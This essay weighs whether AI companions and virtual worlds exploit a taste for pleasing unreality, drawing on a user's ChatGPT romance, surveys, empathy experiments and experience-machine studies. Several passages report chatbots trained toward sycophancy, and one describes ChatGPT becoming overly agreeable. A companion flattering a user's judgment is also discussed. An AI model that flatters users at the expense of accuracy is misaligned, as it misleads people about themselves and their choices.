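# Whether AI companions and immersive systems exploit a human preference for pleasing unreality

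## The charge and its five premises

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, such as Replika, but many more people use a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in the same way. Immersive systems are game worlds and virtual- or augmented-reality environments in which a person acts and feels present for long stretches. Both can offer pleasing unreality, meaning an experience that people enjoy partly because something it presents, such as affection, achievement or agreement, is absent or not what it seems. Critics charge that the companies that make these products exploit the taste for such experiences. Defenders reply that the products give people comfort, practice and fun, and that adults can decide for themselves how much they value these benefits.

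One well-documented case of long use began in the summer of 2024, when a nursing student who goes by Ayrin online set up ChatGPT to answer as a boyfriend called Leo. Hill (2025) reported in *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* that Ayrin came to spend more than 20 hours a week on the app, and that her phone recorded 56 hours in one week. She used Leo for erotic chat, anatomy quizzes before exams and encouragement at the gym. Her husband, who lived thousands of miles away, knew about Leo and did not mind. Ayrin was more troubled by it, telling Hill, "I think about it all the time." She moved from a free account to a $20-a-month plan and then to a $200 one, although the couple were trying to save money. She never believed Leo was a person, but she said the feelings were real.

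The affair ended within a few months of Hill's article. According to Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times follow-up, OpenAI changed ChatGPT early in 2025 to bring users back daily, and the chatbot became overly agreeable. Ayrin had valued Leo partly for telling her when she was wrong. She talked to it less and spent more time with people from an online group for those with AI partners. She developed feelings for one of them and asked her husband for a divorce. By the end of March she hardly opened ChatGPT, but she kept paying $200 a month until she cancelled in June.

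### The argument

Set out in full, the charge against such systems has five premises:

1. The system offers something unreal in a respect that matters.
2. It attracts people more strongly than the good it does them would warrant.
3. It displaces real relationships or work: time or effort moves from these to the substitute.
4. Users would not endorse their own use on reflection, that is, after calm thought with the relevant facts in view.
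5. The company builds or trains the system to profit from the gap between its pull and its benefit.

The conclusion is that the system exploits a preference for pleasing unreality. Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of their needs or weaknesses for one's own gain.

Ayrin's story supports some of these premises much better than others. By her own account, Leo's affection was unreal, and she was plainly drawn to it strongly. The evidence of displacement is mixed. She worried that she was investing in ChatGPT instead of her husband, and a close friend worried about the hours she spent on it, yet she had a busy social life throughout and left her marriage for a man she had met through the online group. Her own judgment also wavered, as she felt guilty about the obsession but in the same months credited Leo with helping her grow. OpenAI had not set out to design the lover she wanted,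 since it had trained its models to refuse erotica and she had to work around the warnings. It did later tune the product to bring users back daily, but in her case that backfired.

Each premise can hold without the others. Few readers think less of a novel because its people are unreal. Someone may refresh a news site forty times a day, long after they stop learning anything, though the news is real. A new baby displaces friends and work about as thoroughly as anything can, and most parents endorse the exchange. Another person may get real comfort from a chatbot without harming any friendship, and still decide on reflection that the habit is beneath them. The premise about profit is the least independent, since it depends on the gap existing for somebody. Even so, a company can try to profit from such a gap and fail.

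If only some of the premises hold, the conclusion depends on which ones. If a system pulls people too hard and crowds out their friends, and they regret it, but nobody designed it to do this or gains from it, there is a bad habit to treat and perhaps a design to fix, but no exploiter. If users lose time with other people but endorse the exchange with the facts in view, a critic who still objects has to argue that contact with reality is worth having even for people who would, after thought, give it up. The usual support for that view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a life of perfectly simulated experiences. If everything holds except the unreality, the complaint is the one people already make about casinos. Without displacement, the charge survives in a weaker form, because a company can overcharge a lonely person for comfort even if that person loses no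 friends. And if people enjoy an illusion about as much as it is good for them, the company selling it is doing what a cinema does.

The full charge requires all five premises to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. They are surely not independent, since a system that attracts people more than its benefits justify is also more likely to displace something. This dependence raises the figure, but good evidence for one premise still does not establish the others. The charge may also be true of some users and products but not others, in which case a critic should estimate how many people it applies to.

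### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

The worry is much older than the current products. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and turned the statement back as a question, so a remark about the user's mother produced a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The incident disturbed him, and he became a prominent critic of giving human roles to computers. ELIZA was an artificial conversation partner with some of the appeal of current products, but no company had an interest in keeping the secretary talking to it.

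Online worlds added that interest. Shared text-based game worlds date from the late 1970s. Graphical successors such as EverQuest (1999) and World of Warcraft (2004) charged a monthly fee, and advancing in them could take hundreds of hours. The other players were real people, which complicates the premise about unreality. The public argument was mostly about lost sleep, work and schooling.

In 2017, the company Luka launched Replika, a phone app that gave each user a single customizable companion. Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*, cites the company's count of more than 42 million registered users, which includes people who signed up and never came back. Luka advertises the companion as "always on your side", so agreement is part of what it sells.

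ChatGPT arrived in late 2022 as a general tool, and many people seem to have started confiding in it without planning to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare this to how friendships form at work. A user asks for help with a tense email, vents about the colleague it is addressed to, gets a warm reply, and says more next time. They put emotional support at roughly 3% of the very large number of interactions on general platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude.

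### How many people use them

The clearest figures on companion use come from Britain. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before starting a month-long trial of chatbots that try to build a bond with the user. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. For these purposes, 68% had used general-purpose chatbots and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship. A chart note in AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* indicates that these last two percentages cover only people who reported some such use, so dedicated apps reached about 2% of the whole sample.

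US estimates of companion use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counted 27% of adult internet users as companion users, but its definition included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Within that group, 66% had used one to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those who turned to one when lonely make up about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship, so the two surveys differ less than their headline figures do. General chatbots dominate here too. In Elon's group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service where users design and talk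 to invented characters. About 31% called their chatbot a friend, though only 11% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family.

In Verasight's poll of 1,000 US adults, *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% said they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. These figures are hard to reconcile with the others unless many respondents were thinking of ChatGPT.

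Surveys of American teenagers differ even more. In Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month, under a definition that could include ChatGPT or Claude. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed teenagers for Pew in autumn 2025 and asked about particular uses instead. They found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. These narrower questions are probably a better guide to how many people seek company from chatbots, but they can miss some who do. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which just under 12% gave companionship as their main motive, but slightly over half described the chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

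In YouGov's *Technology Usage* (2026), 7% of US adult citizens said they currently use a virtual reality headset, and 71% said they had never used one. Most immersive use is in games played on ordinary screens.

### Ratings and revenue

The premise about design is worded "builds or trains" because a product can come to please people too well without anyone having planned it. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word. This training makes it fluent but not very helpful, so developers train it further on human ratings. People see two answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores mean even odds,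 and if A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The developer then has the chatbot write many answers and adjusts it toward the ones that score well. Some developers let another model do part of the rating.

The score measures whether someone liked an answer when they read it. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect these preferences in single interactions, whereas people then use the models for months. According to Hill, the same ratings make chatbots tend toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

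Companion apps commonly offer free access and charge for more messages, longer memory, voice or a romantic setting. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) counted 110 such platforms and found products for care, for transactional companionship and for something like courtship. General chatbots sell subscriptions similarly. Ayrin first paid because she had hit the message limit on a free account, and when a co-worker asked what she would pay for a Leo that never forgot, she said a thousand dollars a month. Shi and colleagues argue that companies therefore have strong incentives to maximize engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. This is right for a service funded by advertising, which can sell ads for every extra hour of use, but it needs qualification for flat subscriptions. A subscriber who chats for 56 hours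 pays no more than one who chats for two, and costs more to serve. The company needs that subscriber to renew, and long hours matter to it mainly as a sign that renewal is likely.

### What surveys and trials can show

Much of the evidence on the premises about pull and displacement comes from surveys, which can show only that two things go together. In the Character.AI study, heavy users with few friends offline reported lower well-being, especially if they had come for companionship. The chatbot may have made them feel worse, or people who already felt bad and had few friends to tell may have used it more. A third factor, such as illness or a recent bereavement, could also have caused both the heavy use and the low well-being. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

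A randomized trial addresses this problem by assigning people to groups at random. If a lottery assigns a thousand people to a warm chatbot and another thousand to a cool one, the two groups will be alike on average in loneliness, health and everything else, measured or not. Any later difference too large to be chance must then come from the chatbot. This inference applies only to what was randomly assigned. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's warmth and the topic of conversation, but not whether a person talked to it every weekday for a month or just once, and they decline to draw causal conclusions from that comparison.

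Trials are also limited because their participants did not choose the treatment. Kirk and colleagues paid people £12 an hour to hold conversations of five to ten minutes. The average effect on these volunteers may be a poor guide to the effect on someone who seeks out a companion, pays for it and talks to it for 20 hours a week, and ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign people to do that. Most evidence on the heaviest users will therefore continue to come from surveys, chat logs and interviews.

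## What is unreal about a virtual world or an AI companion

The charge assumes that these systems offer something unreal in a way that matters, but "unreal" can mean at least four things. A game world is unreal because it consists of data. A story is unreal because it is fiction, and the user knowingly plays along. A companion's affection is unreal if the user believes that the chatbot cares about them and it does not. Flattery can also give people an unreal picture of themselves, such as how good their novel is or how blameless they were in a quarrel. A single session might involve one of these or all four. People can enjoy a game world or a story without believing anything false, so the false belief about the chatbot and the false self-image are the more obvious places to look for harm.

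### Virtual objects

In *The Virtual and the Real*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual worlds are real. He defends virtual digitalism, the view that virtual objects are real digital objects. On this view, a sword in an online game is a data structure that physically exists in the company's computers. It has causal powers, because changing it changes what every player sees, and unlike a daydream, it exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it. Seeing it need not involve an illusion, since an experienced player sees it as a virtual sword and does not mistake it for steel. For Chalmers, whether a virtual thing is a genuine instance of its kind depends on the kind. A virtual calculator is a real calculator, because anything that calculates in the right way is one, but a virtual cat is a real digital object and not a real cat. He concludes that life in virtual worlds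 can have roughly the same sort of value as life outside them.

His main opponents are fictionalists. McDonnell and Wildman (2020) draw on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a fiction is a prop that prescribes what people should imagine. If children agree to imagine that tree stumps are bears, only the stumps are real. Similarly, the data and the headset are real props, but the players imagine the dragon. McDonnell and Wildman argue that this account groups virtual reality with other works that represent things and better describes what using it is like.

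Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that games always reproduce only some features of what they represent, and he finds part of their value in the difference. A farming game, for example, can include sowing and harvesting but leave out the back pain. This is close to what pleasing unreality means, but Juul does not see it as a fault.

Chalmers has since replied to these critics in *The Virtual as the Digital*, which clarifies what kind of digital object he means. Champagne (2024) still disagrees, and compares him to a teenager who heard the plot of a film about a simulated world and asked who cares if it's real. The comparison seems a little unfair, since Chalmers claims that virtual things are real, not that reality is unimportant.

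The charge depends little on who wins this dispute. Both sides can agree that the dragon will not burn anyone, and that the forty people who spent an evening killing it really did have to coordinate. The players may have been enjoying a fiction, as the fictionalists hold, but people don't object to that in novels. They may instead have been handling real digital objects, as Chalmers holds, and still have wasted their time. It matters more whether people mistake a virtual thing for something it is not, which in the case of AI companions would be a friend.

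### Friendship and mutual care

Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, sets out the case against chatbot friendship most explicitly, and uses "friendship" broadly enough to cover some romances. The argument has three premises:

1. Two parties are friends only if each cares about the other for the other's sake, and this disposes each of them to look after the other for the other's sake.
2. A chatbot does not care about anyone for their own sake, because current language models lack consciousness, emotions and deep values.
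3. Nobody can look after a chatbot for its own sake, because that would mean furthering interests it has in its own right, and it has none.

It follows that the friendship fails on both sides. Helton explains the third premise by comparing chatbots to cars and record collections. People look after these carefully, and in a sense a car does well when it runs well. But it has an interest in running well only because of what its owner wants and what cars are for. On this view, a user devoted to a chatbot is in the position of a devoted car owner.

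One could object that a disposition to care is a fact about the person who has it, so a user could have one even if the chatbot cannot benefit. Helton replies that friendship is valuable partly because it is reciprocal, so the disposition requires a recipient who can receive the care. This step is the most contestable, but the argument does not need it. If the chatbot does not care about the user, the first condition already fails, and the argument only requires one side to fail.

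The philosopher Valerie Tiberius reaches a similar conclusion by a less strict argument in her 2026 book *Artificially Yours*. In Sventek's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, Tiberius describes an ideal friendship as a close one in which both people enjoy each other, do things together, and care about each other for the other's sake. Companion chatbots cannot meet this standard at present, but neither do plenty of human friendships. Tiberius thinks those friendships can still be good because they are useful or fun, or because they make us better people, and chatbots sometimes have this kind of value too. According to Charles Barbour's review in Open Forum, *Artificially yours…*, the book's central distinction is between being loved and feeling loved, and Tiberius holds that a chatbot can provide only the feeling. She also values the "friction" of human friends, who are often difficult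 and so give us practice in tolerance.

Defenders of companions can accept nearly all of this and deny that it matters much. Aristotle distinguished friendships of utility and of pleasure from friendships of virtue, and people get a lot out of the first two without much mutual devotion. Someone may train with the same gym partner for years and never learn their surname. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) also sympathetically describes a view of empathy on which what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for, whatever the source. This is a good defence of using a chatbot for comfort, but a poor one of calling the result love. It also fails for a user who wants to be loved and would not settle for feeling loved.

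In *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), Helton argues that "pseudo-friendships" with chatbots are bad for people in one way even when the comfort is real. In a pseudo-friendship, a person tries to exercise the capacity for friendship on a chatbot, and the attempt has to fail. Helton thinks obstructing a central human capacity is bad in itself for a person, much as it is bad to have someone persistently block your way along a pavement. The benefits may still outweigh this harm, for instance for a very isolated person. Using a chatbot to practise conversation or relieve boredom is not a pseudo-friendship, because the user is not attempting friendship.

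The best objection seems to be one in a reader's comment under the post. If I tie my legs together for a comedy act, I obstruct my walking, but nothing has gone wrong, because I meant to do it. Likewise, someone who knows that a chatbot cannot be a friend, but relates to it as one to feel less lonely, may succeed at exactly what they set out to do. Helton's argument works well for users who really want mutual care. For other users, it depends on the claim that friendship has an objective value that a person can fail to achieve without minding, and many people will not accept that claim.

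Most users probably know what they are talking to. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) cite earlier research in which people see AI as unable to truly feel or care. Arnet (2025), in *Can an AI Be Your Friend?*, notes that many teenagers report social interactions with AI companions but only 9% explicitly consider them friends. This is only indirect evidence about heavy users. The word "friend" is also a rough guide to what users believe, since someone can call a chatbot a friend out of affection, or avoid the word and still feel loved.

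The premise that chatbots do not care is disputed too. Helton mostly assumes it rather than arguing for it, and applies it only to current models. *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* attributes "functional emotions" to the models and cites an Anthropic paper arguing for the same view. A functional emotion is an internal state that affects behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anything is felt. Such a state might be enough for caring if caring about someone means being reliably moved to help them, but not if caring requires feeling. A chatbot's declarations of love can't settle this, because a model that learned from human writing would produce them whether or not it cared.

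Barbour also reports Tiberius's argument that even a conscious machine would be so alien to us that mutual care would almost certainly be impossible. That seems too strong. Dogs have fairly alien minds, and most owners would say that the care goes both ways. A better reason to doubt that a person and a chatbot could care for each other is that the company running the chatbot can change its character. Ayrin's Leo became more flattering because OpenAI changed ChatGPT, and whatever concern the earlier Leo had for her, if any, had no influence on the change.

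### Deception without a false belief

A user who knows all this is not deceived in the ordinary sense of being made to believe something false, but may still have a false impression. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Helton thinks companions can have a similar effect, so that people regularly experience a relationship as mutually caring while correctly judging that it is not.

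In studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants read replies to distressing situations and knew which ones ChatGPT had written. They still rated the ChatGPT replies as more effortful than the human ones, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale in the first study. A model writes such a reply in seconds, without effort. Some participants may have meant only that the text looked elaborate, but it is at least odd to credit software with more effort than a person.

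A chatbot can even be honest about the limits of the connection and still sound like an attentive friend. In Wisdom of Crowds' *Ciceronian Questions for My LLM*, a user asks ChatGPT whether their connection is one-sided. It replies that the connection "isn't truly mutual", adds that this doesn't make it empty, and asks how the user feels about that.

Make-believe is different because it does not require belief. A reader who cries over a death in a novel is responding to something she imagines, and her sadness does not mean that she half believes it. She can put the book down, and she does not act as though a real person had died. Self-deception is different again, because people have good evidence for an unwelcome fact and avoid looking at it, for example by never asking the chatbot a question that would expose it.

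These three conditions look alike from the outside. In each, someone sends tender messages to a machine and will say, if asked, that it is a machine. The best test is probably what the person does when something outside the conversation is at stake. Someone who turns down a dinner to avoid hurting the chatbot is letting the fiction influence a decision it should not. Ayrin's behavior is mixed on this test. She spent money on Leo that she was trying to save, but she lost interest when its praise became indiscriminate, which suggests she was judging what it told her.

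Users' knowledge that an AI companion is artificial does not by itself refute the charge that it exploits them. An impression of being loved can influence how people spend their evenings even when they would never claim it is true. But a critic who makes this argument has to demonstrate that influence, and strong feelings are not enough evidence, since novels produce them too.

### What an AI label changes

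Experiments that vary the label on a message can separate the effect of the message from the effect of believing that a person wrote it. In the best known, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people recruited online described a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each then received a reply, either from another participant who had been told to make the writer feel understood, or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers matched the replies for length and varied the labels independently of the source, so some people read a chatbot's reply labelled as human and others read a human's reply labelled as AI.

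In all, 456 people rated their reply on scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages in cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reruns the study's data:

| | Felt heard | Reply was accurate | Felt connected to the responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply | 5.74 | 5.92 | 4.71 |
| A person wrote the reply | 5.17 | 5.24 | 4.07 |
| Label said AI | 5.13 | 5.44 | 3.94 |
| Label said human | 5.81 | 5.75 | 4.88 |

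The chatbot's replies made people feel 0.57 points more heard than a human's did, but an AI label made them feel 0.68 points less heard, or about half a standard deviation. The label had nearly the same effect whether the chatbot or a human wrote the reply. The two effects roughly cancel, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* confirms that people who saw accurate labels felt equally heard by the chatbot and the human.

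The AI label lowered ratings of accuracy by 0.32 points, feeling heard by 0.68 and connection by 0.93. These differences are fairly sensible, because a summary of someone's troubles is just as accurate whoever wrote it, whereas connection seems to need someone to connect with. Even so, people who believed they were reading a chatbot's reply gave an average rating of 5.13 for feeling heard, well above the midpoint of the scale.

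Larger studies have since found the same penalty. In the nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,000 participants rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. Participants also felt less positive when they suspected that a person had used AI to help write the message.

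On each trial, Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in a situation and choose a human or an AI reply, then gave them one that really came from that source. In the three studies that worked this way, participants chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher and felt more heard by them. The gap in feeling heard was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale in the second study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It was only 0.21 in the third, where the human replies came from crisis responders and the best-rated amateurs. So much of the AI advantage in this literature is over people who aren't especially good at consoling strangers in writing, and none of these studies compares a chatbot with an old friend.

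The chatbots may succeed partly by following a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues classified ten tactics of empathic language, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what someone said, and argue that language models consistently use a well-liked template built from them. This helps explain how people can feel heard when perhaps nobody is hearing them. The use of a template doesn't show that the comfort is worthless, since condolence letters follow one too.

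These results suggest that laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI will do less than their supporters might hope. Disclosure is clearly useful where people might believe they are talking to a person, as on a dating site, but most companion users never believed that. The AI label gave readers in the experiments new information, whereas people who installed a companion app already know it is AI, so the effect on them is probably smaller than 0.68 points. The experiments also measured reactions to short written replies, and a bond that has lasted for months may be harder to weaken.

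Where disclosure does work, it takes away some comfort along with the illusion. It also does not correct two of the more serious false beliefs. A user may know that a companion is software and still believe that it loves them. And if a chatbot calls someone's business plan brilliant, knowing that the praise came from a chatbot does not tell them whether the plan is good. A rule to address these beliefs would have to cover what chatbots tell people about themselves and about their users.

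### Four cases

Suppose a woman reads novels every evening and grieves for the characters. The characters are unreal, but she has no false beliefs about them and does not expect them to care about her. A novel cannot flatter her personally, because every reader gets the same words. In her case, the premise about unreality is either false or true only in a way that does not matter.

Two people may have met only in virtual reality, where their surroundings are data and their bodies are avatars. If each cares about the other and would help in a crisis, they meet both of Helton's conditions and are friends on any account in this section. They may still be wrong about each other. David Velleman's *Virtual Selves* points out that a young female avatar may belong to an older man, who might later talk about choosing a tight dress to show off his figure. Velleman says the obvious interpretation of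 such remarks is that they are make-believe. If the friend hasn't understood this, the man has really deceived them, and the technology has only made it easier.

A man who enjoys his companion as fiction is closer to the novel reader than to the friends. He knows that the affection is scripted, likes it anyway, and doesn't feel cheated. But unlike the novel reader, he is a character in the story. When the companion praises his judgment or takes his side against his sister, the scripted words are about his actual judgment and his actual sister. He could treat the affection as fiction and still come away with too high an opinion of himself. In his case, the unreality that matters is the flattery, and he may not notice it because he is on guard against mistaking the affection for real.

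The last user believes that her companion loves her. If current models cannot care, she is wrong about the thing she values most in the relationship, and the premise holds in full. If it is an open question whether they can, she is more confident than the evidence allows. That is a smaller error, but a company could still profit from it. Labeling the companion as an AI would tell her nothing new. She would need to know whether it has any concern for her, and whether that concern would remain after the next update.

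## Whether people prefer reality to pleasant illusion

Part of the charge is that people would reject a comforting illusion if they knew it was one. If so, a user who learned that her AI companion does not love her would mind, even if her evenings with it felt the same as before. Many philosophers think nearly everyone would mind, and their main evidence is Robert Nozick's 1974 "experience machine" thought experiment. Since 2010, researchers have surveyed people to test whether they respond to it as Nozick expected, and for the reasons he gave.

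### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine a machine that can give people any experience they want. A woman in the machine believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses her experiences two years at a time, and while inside she does not know she is in the machine. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her outside. Nozick asks whether readers would plug in for life, and expects them to refuse.

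Nozick's target was hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. His argument also applies to any other theory on which only experiences count. If one of these theories were true, people would have no reason to refuse the machine, because it offers better experiences than ordinary life. They do refuse, so they must care about something besides experience. Nozick suggests that people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. In his view, they also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build, and they want to be a certain sort of person, while someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. He then imagines further machines to satisfy these desires, including one that turns users into whoever they want to be and one that produces in the world whatever results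 they would have produced. He thinks people would still object, because the machines would be living their lives for them.

Even if most people refuse to enter the experience machine, that does not prove contact with reality is good for them, because most people could be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it is worth caring about. The inference fails if something else explains the refusals better, and most of the experiments have tested other explanations.

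When Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, he put less weight on what people want. He wrote that connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it, a claim no poll could directly refute. One of his examples is closer to an AI companion than the tank is. Few parents would wish for their children a happy life in which friends only pretended to admire their work and a seemingly faithful spouse had secret affairs, even if the children never found out.

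People mostly refuse the experience machine. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) chose reality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 philosophers who answered the question in 2020 also leaned towards refusing, and 13% leaned towards entering.

### Reversing the choice

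People who refuse a pleasant illusion might only be showing that they dislike giving up what they have. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes two studies that illustrate this status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In one, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About half should have swapped if they were following their tastes, but only about 10% did. In the other, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% in each of two groups preferred the combination labelled as their own, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

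Answers to Nozick's question cannot show whether people value reality or just prefer what they already have, because the life they already have is also the real one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a reversal test for such cases. The researcher keeps the same options but makes the machine the status quo and reality the change. People who value reality should then leave the machine, while people who just want to keep what they have should stay.

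In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that a computer program had generated their whole lives so far, and that they could now disconnect or stay. In *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*, Vlad gives the share who would stay in each of four versions. When real life was a maximum-security prison, 87% would stay, compared with 50% when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. When De Brigard said nothing about real life, 46% would stay, and 59% would when he added that it was not at all like the life they knew.

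De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have been living, whether it is real or virtual. He still gives this explanation, along with risk aversion, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

I would not read the results quite so confidently.

The prison version hardly tests attachment to reality, since Nozick had already set aside comparisons with extremely bad lives. In the version without details, 54% would have left everything they knew for a reality about which De Brigard had told them nothing. If status quo bias had been as strong as it was with the mugs, only about 10% would have left. A wish to live in reality is the obvious candidate to explain why so many more would leave, though curiosity could explain some of it. The samples were also tiny. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, puts them at 24 students per version, so a result near 50% has a margin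 of error of about 20 points either way, and the difference between 46% and 50% is one student.

### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's cases turn status quo bias in favour of the machine rather than removing it. Weijers tried to cancel the bias with a case about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and either way he will forget the choice and believe he is in reality. Weijers asked 77 students which option would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and 55% chose the machine.

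Weijers breaks down the rise from 16% to 55% by comparing intermediate versions. Rewording the case to remove distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work, added 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a life already split between the machine and reality added about 12 more. Only this last change alters the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the rise, although people may also find it easier to ignore the status quo when judging somebody else's life.

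According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found that 34% of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. He also found signs of overactive imagination in 10% of the refusals, such as calling the machine scary or unnatural. A reasonable objection to this classification, raised in the encyclopedia, is that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

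*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists use results like these to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their view. But they still have to explain why 45% of the students recommended reality to a man who would be much less happy there and would never know the difference.

### Losing other people

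The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students may have had a good reason to stay plugged in, since unplugging could have meant losing all their friends and relatives. Wanting to keep those people is not a bias, unlike valuing a mug more because one already owns it.

Weijers asked 140 US adults recruited online to consider a permanent place in a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% said they should accept. Another 101 read the same text but were also told that all their family and friends had gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. In this group, 68% said they should accept. Weijers infers that reality loses about half its value for people once they have lost their existing relationships.

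This explains some of the pull of the status quo, but it also supports Nozick in one respect. In the machine, the first group would have had better copies of the people they were leaving. Anyone who stayed out to keep their family therefore preferred the real people to improved copies, which is the kind of preference for reality most relevant to AI companions.

In Weijers's first group, people who were more interested in virtual reality, or had felt more depressed in the past week, were more likely to plug in. Each extra point of interest on a seven-point scale was associated with 37% lower odds of refusing. Some of these links may be due to chance, because Weijers measured many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, and neither link appeared in the second group. If the link with depression is real, it may be because depressed people have less to lose by leaving reality,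 rather than because they care less about it.

### When the pleasure is equal

Nozick's machine and Weijers's both offer more pleasure than reality does, so choosing the machine may show only that people value pleasure more than reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) uses the term pleasure-weighted non-hedonism for the view that reality is good for people in itself, but a much more pleasant life can outweigh it. This view fits De Brigard's results reasonably well, since far more of his students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

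Rowland then rewrote the Boris case so that both lives would be equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said Boris should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or still believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist thinks. It also raises the "freebie problem": if choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, just in case. Rowland points out that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes. This answers the first objection fairly well but not the second.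 The study therefore shows the direction of people's preference but not its strength. The direction is still worth knowing, because hardly anyone chose the unreal life because it was unreal.

Hindriks and Douven compared the experience machine with a less invasive offer, a pill that produces pleasant experiences. The encyclopedia reports that 29% would use the machine and 53% would take the pill. Someone on the pill still lives among real people and sees the world as it is, but feels better about it than the facts warrant. People seem to tolerate unearned good feelings more readily than a false world, although the pill's familiarity may also explain part of the difference.

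### Doubts about the surveys

Most of these respondents were students at English-speaking universities or Americans who take surveys for money. Smith gave a version of De Brigard's neutral case to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% would have stayed connected, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students. Weijers thinks Smith's wording, which stressed having to start life over, may explain most of the gap.

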